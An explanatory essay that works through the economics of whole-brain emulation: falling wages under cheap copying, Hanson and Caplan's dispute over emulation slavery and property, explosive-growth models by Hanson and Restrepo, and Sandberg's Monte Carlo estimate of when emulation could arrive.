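Copying favours whoever is best at the job, even by a little. A second lawyer might get 10% more done per hour but cost $10 million to train. With 1,000 copies of each, she charges $5.45 for the work the first lawyer does in an hour for $5.10. With 100,000 copies of each, her training adds only a cent an hour, and she charges $4.55 for the same work, while the first lawyer charges $5.00. A human lawyer who was 10% better could not be copied to meet the extra demand, so clients would just wait longer for her.

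In the 2012 talk, Hanson guesses that most emulations might be copies of about 300 people. His 1994 paper gives some reasons why the workforce might not become that concentrated. Thousands of copies of one person think alike, which is a handicap in creative trades. Workers also learn most of a job from the people around them, so a copy trained in law still has to learn how a particular office works.

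Whoever pays for the training needs some control over the copies. Once the million dollars is spent, running another trained copy costs only $5 an hour. If anyone could run one, competition would push the price down to $5 and the investor would never recover the money. Hanson compares this to software, which companies sell for well above the cost of one more copy. He suggests that copies of the same person might decide together how many copies to make. So free entry here means that anyone can scan and train another person, even if they can't copy a lawyer somebody else has trained.

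Theft would undermine this control, and Hanson expects emulations to be obsessed with preventing it. He also imagines "open source" workers, who can be run by anyone who supplies the hardware and accepts a few conditions. If an open-source lawyer costs $5 an hour, a lawyer who gets 20% more done can charge up to $6.

### How fast should a copy run?

Running an emulation twice as fast takes about twice as much computing power, but the emulation still has the same brain to store. Let c be the cost of an hour's computing at human speed, m the cost of an hour's memory, and s the speed relative to a human (v in the formula for an hour's work above). An hour on the clock then costs cs + m. The emulation experiences s hours in that time, so

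cost of one experienced hour = (cs + m)/s = c + m/s

If the $5 consists of $4 for computing and $1 for memory, the costs are:

| Speed | Cost of an hour on the clock | Cost of an experienced hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/1,000 | $1.004 | $1,004 |
| 1/10 | $1.40 | $14 |
| 1 | $5 | $5 |
| 10 | $41 | $4.10 |
| 1,000 | $4,001 | $4.001 |

Slow emulations are expensive workers because they occupy memory for a long time while doing little work. Hanson proposes that emulations employers no longer need could run slowly in retirement, when the cost of staying in existence matters more than the cost of getting work done. He says that running a retired emulation at a thousandth of human speed would be very cheap, and that it could watch the future go by quickly.

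Retirement wouldn't be so cheap with the numbers in the table, where the retired emulation runs a thousand times slower but still costs a fifth as much per clock hour. If memory made up only a thousandth of the original $5, the cost would fall to about one cent. Memory costs more than computing at any speed below m/c, here a quarter of human speed, and slowing down much further saves little. As AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains, Hanson therefore wanted to know how much memory and how much computing a brain uses. Memory determined the number of chips in the hardware estimate above, which suggests that retirement won't be cheap unless slow emulations can keep their data on slower, cheaper storage.

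At the other end, speed always lowers the cost of an experienced hour, but there is soon little left to save. Going from human speed to ten times human speed saves 90 cents, and any further increase can save at most another 10 cents. Hanson assumes that computing cost stays proportional to speed up to about ten million times human speed, but fast emulations have other costs because they notice signal delays that humans wouldn't. By his figures, emulations have to be within about 1,000 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality at 16 times human speed, and within 60 kilometres at 256 times, so they would compete for expensive central sites. While most of their colleagues are still human, extra speed may not be worth even the cost of the hardware.

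Hanson expects emulations to run at different speeds depending on their jobs. One steering a supertanker can run slowly. Managers would run fast, because one manager at 21 times human speed could replace 21 who spend their days in meetings with one another.

### Lower wages and higher total income

An audience member at the 2012 talk asked how wages could fall while the economy grew. Hanson answered that the population would grow much faster than wages fell.

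Economists often treat output Y as a product of powers of labour L and capital K, a form that Hanson also mentions in a footnote to the 1994 paper. Let K include land and all machines except the computers that run emulations, and give labour the conventional two-thirds of income:

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

A is the level of technology. The wage is what one more hour of labour adds to output, so it is proportional to (K/L)^(1/3). Suppose that for each hour a human works, the economy produces $60, of which $40 is wages and $20 goes to the owners of capital and land. For the wage to fall eightfold, to $5, labour has to grow by a factor of 8³, or 512. The economy then has 511 working copies for every human worker, and output grows by a factor of 512^(2/3), or 64, to $3,840.

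In this example, total wages rise from $40 to $2,560, but almost all of that pays for the copies' hardware and power, so no worker is better off from the increase. The owners of capital and land, who used to get $20, now get $1,280. For each hour worked, the income of a person with an average share of the property rises from $60 to $1,285, while the income of a person who owns nothing falls from $40 to $5.

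The size of these gains depends on the formula, which assumes employers can always find something useful for more workers to do. If wages fell eightfold and employers bought less than eight times as many hours, total wages would fall. The example also holds other capital fixed. If that capital grew, employers would want still more copies, and Hanson's growth model starts from this case.

Five dollars may not keep a human alive, because a person needs food and housing, while an emulation needs electricity and hardware. Rents could also rise if computers and factories compete for land. Hanson wrote in IEEE Spectrum, as quoted by a reader on Overcoming Bias, that wages "would fall so far that most humans could not live on them". In *The Age of Em*, he writes that people without property, charity, government support or skill at theft would probably starve.

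Some humans could keep earning more, mainly by serving other humans directly. Jobs that need a body should also last longer, and in 1994 Hanson thought janitors would be safe for longer than programmers. Wages might even rise at first. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* finds that while machines do only a few jobs, they mostly make the remaining human work more valuable. Wages fall later, when machines take over most jobs.

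In 1994 Hanson advised people to own things other than their ability to work, such as shares and real estate. He also thought that loans to emulations could spread the gains, because part of the copies' wages would go to whoever had financed them. The loans would spread the gains only to people who have something to lend.

### When copying is not free

If one firm owns the only good scans, it can choose how many copies to hire out. In the example, employers buy hours in proportion to 1/w³ at a wage w, so the firm's profit is proportional to (w − 5)/w³, which is highest at w = $7.50. The firm makes fewer copies than competing firms would, and makes a profit of $2.50 for every hour a copy works.

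A government could instead limit copying by law. Suppose it issues permits for 63 copies per human worker. Labour grows 64-fold, the wage falls to $10, and a permit is worth $5 an hour. A tax of $5 an hour on each copy would have the same effect on wages, with the money going to the government. These are the results per hour of human work:

| | Wage | Copies per human worker | Income of capital and land | Surplus on the copies |
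| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No emulations | $40 | 0 | $20 | None |
| Free entry | $5 | 511 | $1,280 | None |
| One firm owns the scans | $7.50 | 151 | $569 | $377 to the firm |
| 63 permits per human worker | $10 | 63 | $320 | $315 to permit holders |

Either restriction protects human wages a little and costs the owners of other property a lot. Who receives the surplus matters more to most people than the few extra dollars in wages. If the government gave everyone an equal share of the permits, a person without property would get $325 for each hour worked, compared with $5 under free entry.

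Hanson prefers taxes to bans, with the proceeds going to people who would otherwise lose. He concedes that this taxes the poor to pay the relatively rich, if each copy counts as a person. A ban in one country would probably just move the work elsewhere or into hiding, and in 2012 he said that only a draconian worldwide effort could stop wages from falling. He also argues that delay would help the first few people scanned dominate the market, because they would start with cheaper and faster computers. Billions of copies of a few dozen people might then fill nearly every kind of job.

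*Owning the copies.* The argument so far applies whether the copies are free workers or somebody's property. If they are property, the "wage" is what their owners charge for an hour of work, and competition between owners drives it down to cost in the same way. Hanson says that most of his predictions hold whether a new copy is a slave, takes out a loan or receives a gift. However, an owner can cut the hours of rest or refuse to pay the margin, so ownership could make labour slightly cheaper, though it affects the copy's life much more than it affects wages.

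### Caplan's objections

The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, criticised *The Age of Em* in a series of posts in 2016, but he had already accepted the wage result in a 2011 post on Econlib. There he agreed that wages would fall to subsistence for humans and machines alike, and that humans would live well anyway because they would own land, capital and robots. He summed this up as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after the economist Julian Simon, who was optimistic about population growth, and Thomas Malthus, who was pessimistic about it. In *The behavioral economics of strong AI*, the blogger Eli Dourado also thinks Hanson gets the basic economics "exactly right", though he adds that human behaviour might change the outcome.

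Caplan's general complaint is about rigour: in a 2016 Econlib post, he wished that Hanson had spent far more time defending his foundations. He argued that everything depends on which people get copied, and that no standard theory predicts this. He claimed that if firms copied the most "robot-like" people and enslaved them, at least 90% of the book's details would be wrong.

Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages of *The Age of Em*. In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan scored their claims as about 80% wrong. Hanson recounted in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, using only the 19 claims he thought Caplan had judged fairly. Caplan had marked 12 of them wrong, or 63%. Six of the 12 came from the single assumption that emulations would be robot-like, and without those the figure is about 31%. Five pages can't settle how accurate the book is, but they show where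 the two disagree. On wages, Caplan agreed with a claim on one page that few humans could earn wages in competition with emulations.

In a 2016 Econlib post, Caplan argues that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners needn't spend anything to frighten them. Hanson replies that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots, and that he found no research suggesting that robot-like workers do best in modern jobs. Hanson has the better evidence about lawyers and engineers, but a firm with billions of people to choose from might find someone both brilliant and obedient. If it did, the margin in Hanson's formula would shrink, and wages would reach subsistence sooner.

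Caplan (2016) expects emulations to be enslaved. He predicts that most humans would feel little sympathy for them, so the law wouldn't protect them. He thinks the main selfish reason not to enslave workers is that owners don't know how much each one can do. If an owner threatens to kill everyone who falls below the 90th percentile, for example, he has to kill 90% of his workers. Copying removes this problem, because an owner can run a few dozen copies under threat of death, see what they achieve and demand as much from all the others. Caplan's historical example is Stalin's nuclear scientists, who built a bomb quickly in fear of execution. He doesn't believe that emulations would be conscious, so he regards this future as a good one.

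Hanson had argued that threats of pain seem to work only for routine physical labour, and Caplan had objected that the research covers workers who are free to quit. Commenting on Caplan's post, Peter McCluskey raised another problem. If emulations run fast, an owner who checks on them once a day may be seeing three or four years of their work at a time, which makes close supervision difficult.

Caplan's post replied to *The Future of Slavery*, in which Hanson reviewed the history of slavery. Hanson distinguishes full control of a worker from looser arrangements, such as debt, in which the worker owes payments but chooses the job. He argues that debt should be good enough for complex work, because slavery damages motivation. He adds that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first emulations would be copies of successful volunteers who didn't expect to become slaves. But he concedes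 that if the law allowed slavery, copies of one enslaved worker could fill every job where slavery was profitable. Hanson's review was quick, and another blogger, Hansen (2016), called some of its statements simply wrong and others contestable in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*.

The wage result holds whether or not emulations would be slaves. Caplan points out that a worker's threat to quit has "massive distributional effects", which is true for humans who are hard to replace. But under free entry, an employer can replace a copy that quits with another for $5 an hour, so a copy gains almost nothing by threatening to quit. A slave owner would also gain very little. As a commenter on Hanson's review notes, if an emulation earns 0.1% more than it costs to run, supervision that costs 0.1% uses up the owner's entire gain. The threat to quit does matter in the last two rows of the table, where each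 copy earns a surplus and the threat can affect who keeps it.

Caplan also objects that the book almost ignores biological humans. Hanson himself says they become rich people of leisure almost overnight, and in a post on Econlib Caplan asks why anyone would call the owners of the economy "marginalized". Hanson replies that very little happens to humans during the period he describes. He also expects their share of wealth to shrink, because they invest less well than emulations and spend more of what they earn. In Caplan's scenario, humans keep all the wealth because emulations own nothing.

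Caplan also doubts that humans could keep their property if emulations were as independent as Hanson describes. Fast emulations live through millennia in one human year. If each generation had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance over about a hundred generations would be around 40%. Hanson answers that he offered only "a reasonable hope" that emulations would respect human property, since they would rely on the same laws and financial institutions. Caplan made up the 0.5% figure, and the risk might fall as those institutions aged. But under free entry in the example, an average human gets $1,280 of every $1,285 from property, and would have only the $5 wage without it.

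## How fast would an economy of emulations grow?

The wage example above held all other capital fixed, even though the income of the owners of that capital and land rose from $20 to $1,280. They would presumably invest some of the increase, and once emulations were on sale, they could use it to buy emulated workers.

Hanson explained in his 2012 talk that the slow supply of new workers limits growth. Factories can make machines quickly, but nobody can make people quickly, and a person with 1,000 machines doesn't produce much more than a person with 500. If factories could make workers too, owners could spend their profits on more workers and machines, then spend the profits from those on more of both, without waiting for children to grow up.

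### The reinvestment loop

The simplest model of this has one line:

growth = (reinvested share × yearly net output per emulation) / hardware price

An emulation's net output is what it earns in a year after the cost of power and upkeep, but before the cost of its hardware. Suppose this is $100,000 and owners reinvest half. If the hardware costs $1 million, the $50,000 buys a twentieth of another emulation, and the workforce grows by 5% a year. If the hardware costs $10,000, the same $50,000 buys five more emulations, a growth rate of 500% a year. At that rate, owners who bought once a year would turn one emulation into six, while those who reinvested as the money came in would double their workforce about every seven weeks.

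The formula ignores depreciation, which matters a lot when emulations are expensive. If hardware lasts five years, replacing it takes 20 percentage points off both growth rates. The million-dollar workforce then shrinks by 15% a year, while the cheap one still grows by 480%. The 20,000-chip emulation priced earlier leaves nothing to reinvest at $40,000 an hour.

Net output wouldn't stay at $100,000 either. Free entry pushes the wage down until a copy barely covers its costs, including hardware rent. If investors accept a 10% return, $10,000 of hardware eventually earns $1,000 a year, and reinvesting half of that gives 5% growth. So 500% growth lasts only while workers are scarce. For growth to stay fast after that, hardware has to keep getting cheaper, or something has to keep raising the value of an extra worker.

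In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), Hanson describes a slow and a fast mode of growth. In the slow mode, people invest until returns fall to the lowest they will accept for putting off spending. In the fast mode, only the world's wealth limits investment. He guessed then that the switch to the fast mode was about 150 years away.

### Land, energy and factory time

Scarce inputs lower these rates well before investors lose interest. If a fifth of income goes to land, and machines and buildings grow in proportion to the number of emulations, net output per emulation is inversely proportional to the fifth root of that number. A thousandfold increase in emulations therefore cuts net output per emulation to about a quarter of its starting level, and growth at the $10,000 price drops from 500% to 125%. After a millionfold increase, growth is about 32%.

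The hardware price also has to include anything else a new worker needs. An emulated plumber needs a robot body and tools, and if these cost $90,000, growth falls from 500% to 50%. Energy also limits growth, because building power plants takes energy. If a solar farm takes a year to generate the energy used to make it, and half its output goes to running emulations, the energy supply can't grow by more than 50% a year, however cheap the chips are. Aghion and Jones make the general point that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve.

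*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how fast factories could grow, at most, with existing production methods if robots did the work. Output would double in about ten months if plants ran as long as realistic maintenance allows, and in six months if they never stopped. *The industrial explosion* gives a similar figure for robots. Their number took six years to double last time, but the next doublings might take about a year each with plenty of AI to do the thinking and today's physical technology.

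Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that growth in physical production will start later than growth in AI's mental abilities and be slower. This physical growth would begin with AI directing human workers, continue with robot factories, and perhaps reach doublings in days or weeks with molecular-scale machines. Emulated lawyers don't need robot bodies, but they run on chips made in factories, so the limits on physical production apply to them too. A doubling time of a few weeks therefore requires new manufacturing technology as well as cheap emulations.

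### Hanson's growth model

*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) is a more careful version of the same reasoning. Hanson starts from the product-of-powers formula used above for wages and gives computers a term of their own:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ,  L = H + U

Y and A are again output and technology. M is ordinary computers, which complement human labour, and K is all other capital, including education. Labour L is the sum of human labour H and labour U by machines that can substitute for people, such as emulations.

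Investors hold each kind of capital up to the point where it earns the going return. Other capital then grows as fast as output does, at a rate g. Computers multiply faster, at g + p, where p is the rate at which their price falls, because the same spending buys more of them every year. If technology improves at rate a and the human population grows at rate h, growth before the machines take over must satisfy

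g = a + αh + βg + γ(g + p), so g = (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

Once machines can do human jobs, labour multiplies as fast as computers do:

g = a + βg + (α + γ)(g + p), so g = (a + (α + γ)p) / (1 − α − β − γ)

Hanson sets α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02. He assumes that technology improves by 1% a year, the population grows by 1.5% a year, and computer prices halve every two years. In his model, the economy grows by 4.3% a year before the change, doubling every 16 years, and by 45% a year after it, doubling every 18 months.

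Hanson's result depends heavily on the price of computers, which may not keep falling as fast as he assumed in the 1990s. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a comment on a newer growth model, show that the price of microprocessor performance fell by 48% a year in 1994–2004 but by only 8% a year in 2008–2013, though they add that graphics chips have kept improving for longer. The second row below is Hanson's case, and the others use different rates in his formula. The times of 1.3 and 4.1 years are those given earlier for calculating speed and for links between chips.

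| Price of computers | Growth before | Growth after | Doubling time after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halves every 1.3 years | 5.1% | 67% | 1.0 years |
| Halves every 2 years | 4.3% | 45% | 1.5 years |
| Halves every 4.1 years | 3.6% | 24% | 2.9 years |
| Falls 8% a year | 3.2% | 14% | 4.9 years |
| Stays the same | 2.9% | 4.3% | 16 years |

The bottom row shows that if hardware stopped improving, the ability to manufacture workers would add surprisingly little to long-run growth, only about a percentage point and a half, after an initial burst while copies filled the available jobs. Nearly all of the 45% comes from workers getting cheaper every year. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson gives a higher estimate and thinks the ability to manufacture workers could double or quadruple growth by itself, but there too he attributes the rest of the increase to falling computing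 costs and faster innovation.

The result is also sensitive to the exponents. They add up to 0.77, and the remaining 0.23 can be read as the share of land and other things that nobody can make more of. When Hanson raises all three exponents by 20%, which leaves only about 0.08, the economy doubles in under six months. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* finds that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth once capital can substitute very well for labour. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that such predictions depend on a knife-edge condition, because even slightly diminishing returns eventually bring growth back down. That is true in the very long run, but the slowdown can be a long way off, since growth in the land example was still above 100% after the workforce had multiplied a thousandfold.

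#### When wages rise and when they fall

Until machines can compete with people, wages in this model rise with output per person, by about 2.8% a year with Hanson's numbers. After that, a worker can charge only what it would cost to rent a machine. The rent has to cover interest and the machine's loss of value. If a $10,000 computer halves in price every two years and investors want a 10% annual return, its owner needs about $4,500 a year in rent. The rent falls in proportion to the price of computers, so wages also halve every two years.

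Hanson also models machines taking over one kind of job after another, starting where people have the smallest advantage. Suppose this advantage is three times as large in a job at the 75th percentile as in one at the 25th. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows 22% a year, machines go from doing a quarter of the jobs to three-quarters in four years. His equations imply that human wages fall by a quarter over that period, even though output per person more than doubles.

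Wages don't have to keep falling. Some customers may insist on a human waiter or nurse. If such jobs keep the exponent on human labour at 0.05 instead of zero, the economy doubles every 27 months rather than every 18, and wages grow by about 30% a year. At that rate, wages would recover from even a fivefold drop during the transition in less than six years. Whether wages rise or fall in the long run therefore depends on what the owners of capital like to buy, which we can't predict from hardware trends.

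In another variant, Hanson lets technology improve with experience, so economic growth speeds up technological progress, which in turn speeds up growth. The economy then accelerates without limit once machines take over just 4% of human labour's contribution. Computers have probably taken over more than that since the 1990s without causing that acceleration, so this variant is hard to believe. Hanson preferred the version with fixed rates of progress, which he considered more conservative.

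### The argument from past growth

Hanson has a separate argument for very fast growth that doesn't use computers or production functions. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 2000) fits curves to estimates of world output over the last two million years and finds long eras of steady growth separated by abrupt accelerations.

| Era | Output doubled every | Speed-up over the era before |
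| --- | --- | --- |
| Foraging | 225,000 years | |
| Farming | 910 years | about 250-fold |
| Industry | 15 years | about 60-fold |

Hanson writes in IEEE Spectrum that if another era begins and the speed-up is again between 60-fold and 250-fold, the economy will soon double in between a week and a month. However, starting from a doubling time of 15 years, those speed-ups give a range of three weeks to three months. His shorter range roughly matches a starting point of 6.3 years, the industrial doubling time in the curve he preferred in 2000. On that curve, the industrial era was still gathering speed and would not fully take over from farming until about 2020.

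Growth has since fallen short of that curve, which implies that the world economy should have been growing by about 5.5% a year by 2020, and still accelerating. Actual growth has been around 3%. When fitted only to data up to 1900, the curve also predicted that output would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century, while Hanson's other curve, a simple sum of four exponentials, predicted 35-fold growth, much closer to the actual 37-fold. But the sum of exponentials gives a much less precise forecast of the future, since it allows a next doubling time of anything from under three weeks to four years.

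Hanson's forecasts have varied accordingly. When he announced the idea in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), he put the next doubling time at between one month and four years. In the growth model, he cited the same historical work for a median prediction that the economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025, which hasn't happened. The May 2000 version of *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* has doubling times as short as 1.3 weeks. In the December revision, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

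The evidence is indeed weak, because the record contains only two speed-ups. Even if a third came from the same distribution, it would have a two-in-three chance of falling outside the range of the first two, because any of the three is equally likely to be the middle one. The data are also thin for such a long time span. Hanson has 54 points, and the early ones are guesses about population that the economic historian Brad De Long's method converts into output.

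AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth rates have risen roughly in line with the size of the economy, which suggests continuous acceleration rather than separate eras. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* treats both readings as possible. One problem with the continuous reading is that the best smooth curve Hanson could fit reached infinite output in 2004.

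The pattern is a fair answer to the objection that growth can't speed up tenfold because it never has. It can't be used to predict a date or a doubling time, and nothing in it concerns brains, so Hanson connects it to emulation by elimination. He argues that sectors such as farming, energy and transport are each too small a part of a modern economy to transform the whole, but wages make up about two-thirds of income, so a cheap substitute for workers is the most plausible cause of another speed-up.

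### When computing power can do all the work

Newer models mostly leave out emulation and assume that computing power can do any human job. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing. He divides work into bottlenecks, which the economy needs in order to keep growing, and supplementary work, which it doesn't. Food and energy production are probably bottlenecks, while live theatre is probably supplementary.

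As computing power grows, machines take over a share of every bottleneck, because otherwise the fixed supply of human workers would hold everything else back. People may still do some of the same work. If every kind of work is a bottleneck, output settles into

Y = A × (Q + human labour measured in computing power)

Here Q is the total stock of computing power, and A is now the output from one unit of it. Human labour counts as the amount of computing it would take to replace it, and people earn what that computing is worth. Since Q grows and human labour doesn't, output eventually grows as fast as computing power. Restrepo notes that the world's computing power rose a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or 29% a year. At that rate output would double every 2.7 years, and workers who started with half of all income would receive about 7% after ten years.

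AI scientists would make growth faster still. If each advance in technology makes the next one harder, and b measures the strength of this effect, output grows 1 + 1/b times as fast as computing power. With b = 2, output grows one and a half times as fast. Growth doesn't become infinite as long as computing power grows at a steady rate.

Restrepo and Hanson disagree about wages. Restrepo proves that total wages can't end up below their level before AGI. If they did, a group of workers could withdraw into a zone without AGI, produce as they used to, and earn more. The proof works only if those workers don't need anything that the machine economy also uses. If they have to compete with data centres for land, wages could still fall as Hanson describes. Restrepo concedes this, but expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy. Thompson and colleagues are less sure, pointing out that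 work can't create rare minerals.

They also criticise him for assuming the growth of computing power rather than explaining it. A model could explain it by having owners spend part of output on more computers. Growth is then the reinvested share times A, divided by the price of computing power. This is the reinvestment formula from the start of this section with output per machine held constant. If the price keeps falling, growth keeps accelerating. Restrepo's steady growth therefore follows from his assumption about the supply of computing power.

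### What depends on copying brains

None of these growth formulas is specific to brain emulation. In Hanson's model, U can stand for emulations or for any other machine that does human jobs equally well, and in his 2012 talk he listed the population explosion and falling wages among the effects of robots in general. Emulations would still change the growth path in a few ways.

Emulations would take over jobs more abruptly than other kinds of AI. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson compares machines to a rising sea that floods one human task after another as the machines get cheaper. Other kinds of AI are much better at some tasks than at others, so they would take over gradually. An emulation is about as good as a person at most tasks, so once emulations were cheap enough, they would take over most tasks almost at once. In the example where machines went from a quarter of the jobs to three-quarters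 in four years, people's advantage over machines varied threefold across jobs. If it were the same in every job, the switch would take two years with the same growth in output, and wages would halve instead of falling by a quarter.

Pay would also become more equal across occupations. In Restrepo's model, people earn the value of the computing their work saves. An hour of a surgeon's thinking takes about as much computing to emulate as an hour of a clerk's, and many copies can share the cost of the surgeon's training, so desk jobs would all end up paying about the same. With AI built from scratch, some jobs might take far more computing than others, and those jobs would pay more.

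Emulations would probably also get cheaper more slowly than AI. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms did as much for language models between 2014 and 2023 as a 22,000-fold increase in computing, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45. AI can also help find better algorithms. Researchers at METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, wrote in July 2026 that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration from this feedback, though they called their calibration "very loose". Emulation has shortcuts too, such as event-driven updating, but engineers can simplify a brain model only so far before it stops being a copy of that brain.

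How much computing an emulation needs also affects how soon such an economy could begin. Restrepo uses a 2023 estimate that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations per second, and puts a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. All the world's computers would then match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. They could run about 70 copies of the detailed brain model, which needs 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.

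## When would emulation arrive, and which input would come last?

An economy of emulations can't start until engineers have a scan, cell models and enough computing power, so the arrival date depends on whichever is ready last. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, built a small statistical model on this idea and got a median arrival date of 2064. The model takes its levels of detail and computing needs from the 2008 roadmap Sandberg wrote with Bostrom.

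To account for uncertainty, Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios in a Monte Carlo model. In each one, the program drew a random value for every unknown and calculated the result.

| Unknown | What the program draws | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Level of detail | About level 5 on the 2008 scale, with a spread of one level | Opinion at the 2007 workshop |
| Hardware budget | $1 million to $1 billion, with each tenfold step equally likely | Guess |
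| Computing power per dollar | An S-shaped curve fitted to a random resample of past prices | Data, plus an assumed shape |
| Start of serious research | Some time in the 30 years after 2014 | Guess |
| Years from start to a working scan | Average 10, standard deviation 10, with negative draws made positive | Comparison with the human genome project |
| Years from start to good cell models | A much wider spread, with standard deviation 30 | Guess |

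Let C be the computing power the emulation needs, B the budget, and M(t) the computing power that one dollar buys in year t. Then

hardware date = first year in which M(t) × B ≥ C

scan date = research start + years of scanning work

neuroscience date = research start + years of work on cell models

arrival = the latest of the three dates

Only the computing curve uses measurements. Sandberg describes the whole model as largely a combination of his own guesses, laid out so that others can change them.

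### One run, step by step

Suppose the program draws level 5, which requires 10²² operations per second, and a budget of $100 million. Each dollar then has to buy 10¹⁴ operations per second. Suppose also that a dollar bought 10⁹ in 2014 and that this doubles every two years, which simplifies Sandberg's curves because they eventually flatten. Computing power per dollar has to grow 100,000-fold, which takes 16.6 doublings, so the hardware is ready in 2047.

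Research starts in 2026. Scanning takes 14 years and is ready in 2040. The neuroscience needed for the cell models takes 35 years, so it is the last input, and the emulation arrives in 2061.

If emulation needs level 6 instead, C is a thousand times larger. That takes ten more doublings, so the hardware isn't ready until 2067 and becomes the last input. If level 4 is enough, the hardware is ready by about 2021, but emulation still arrives in 2061 because the cell models aren't ready until then. Better hardware brings emulation forward only in the runs where hardware is the last input.

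In this example, raising the level of detail from 5 to 6 delays the hardware date by about as much as cutting the budget from $1 billion to $1 million, which is the entire range of budgets.

### The results, and what they leave out

Sandberg published three versions, which differ only in how they project the price of computing. The last column shows which input came last in the runs that succeeded.

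| Price data and curve | Runs that never succeed | Middle half of arrival dates | Median | Last input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Koh and Magee's data, levelling off | 20% | 2053–2080 | 2064 | Hardware 56%, neuroscience 35%, scanning 8% |
| Nordhaus's data, levelling off | 51% | 2047–2074 | 2059 | Hardware 32%, neuroscience 51%, scanning 17% |
| Exponential, never levelling off | None | 2101–2129 | 2115 | Nearly always hardware |

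In the main version, emulation has a 2.4% chance of arriving before 2040. Scanning seldom comes last because it starts at the same time as the neuroscience and usually takes less time. It takes about 12 years on average once the negative draws are made positive.

All these dates assume that brains can be emulated and that researchers will eventually find the right cell models. They also leave out the runs in which computing never becomes cheap enough. When those runs are counted, only 40% of runs in the main version produce an emulation by 2064. In the Nordhaus version, more than half the runs never produce one, so there is no median date if they are counted.

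The choice of curve can matter more for the arrival date than the uncertainty the model reports. The medians of 2064 and 2115 are 51 years apart, while the middle half of the main version's results covers only 27 years. Sandberg's view that the alternative versions "do not change the conclusions drastically" is therefore hard to accept for the dates.

The fitted curves are also extremely uncertain in the long run. In the main version, the 90% range for computing power per dollar in 2100 covers 37 orders of magnitude, with a top end of 3 × 10⁵² operations per second. Sandberg cites a physical limit of about 10⁴⁰ operations per second per kilogram for a computer that uses single atoms as bits. To reach the top end, a dollar would have to buy three billion tonnes of a computer running at that limit. These extreme values hardly affect the median arrival date, because hardware in those runs is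 plentiful long before anyone needs it, but they do affect the model's estimate of how many emulations people could run.

The model also ignores the cost of energy. When Sandberg calculated power needs separately, the first emulation in some runs used more electricity than the world now generates, but those runs still count as successes in the model. The model has no budget for scanning either, and it ignores storage because Sandberg expected memory to be adequate many years before processing speed. In the later hardware estimates described above, however, memory determines how many chips an emulation needs.

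One figure in the paper seems to have the wrong units. Sandberg writes that emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it needs more than 10²⁷ MIPS (millions of instructions per second), which he calls roughly the level of proteins. The 2008 roadmap puts the protein level at 10²⁶ single operations per second, ten million times less. The error may be only in the label, but if it also affected the calculation, the hardware dates would be too late by about twenty doublings of computing power.

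### Will computing stop getting cheaper?

Hanson objected to the S-shaped curve, which makes computing costs fall to a floor and stay there. He was commenting on the earlier version with Nordhaus's data, where costs approach that floor by about 2040. He found it very implausible that artificial computing would stop getting cheaper while it still cost far more than biological computing, which seems far from the best possible, though he accepted that physics sets limits and that progress may slow. He added that a budget that never grows implies a stagnant economy.

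The point about budgets is right but makes little difference. If budgets grew by 3% a year, they would be about four times larger after 50 years, which is worth only two doublings of computing power.

The point about the floor matters more, since it determines how many runs fail. Hanson's comparison with biology is less convincing, though, because a brain uses its proteins without having to calculate how they behave. Calculating what a protein does could remain more expensive than having one, even if computers became much cheaper than brains for most other work. So if emulation needed molecular detail, it could stay unaffordable even if progress in computing hadn't stalled.

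Removing the floor doesn't by itself make the predicted dates earlier. Sandberg's exponential version has no floor and gives the latest dates of the three, because a single exponential fitted to a century of prices follows the slow long-term average and misses the faster progress after 2000. He could have fitted a steeper line to recent years only, but the answer would then depend largely on the starting year he chose.

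### Why it matters which input is last

Sandberg defines the *overshoot* as the number of emulations that $1 million of hardware can run when the first emulation becomes possible. He chose $1 million because an emulation at about that price could roughly compete with human workers.

When hardware comes last, the overshoot can't be more than one. The project has just managed to afford a single emulation with budget B, so

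overshoot = $1 million / B

which lies between 0.001 and 1 for the budgets in the model. In the invented run with level 6, B is $100 million, so $1 million pays for a hundredth of an emulation.

If neuroscience is the last input to arrive, computers keep improving until it does. In the first invented run, the hardware is ready in 2047 and the cell models in 2061. By 2061 a dollar buys about 120 times as much computing as in 2047, so $1 million runs 1.2 emulations. If the cell models had taken 20 years longer, $1 million would have run more than a thousand.

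The model also allows much larger values. The densest part of the results lies mostly below 1,000, but the top quarter starts at several billion and the top tenth at 10¹⁶. At 10¹⁶, one dollar would run more emulations than there are people alive today. These cases combine a brain that turns out to be simple with decades of cheap hardware, including some of the physically absurd curves described above. Sandberg doesn't know how seriously to take these cases.

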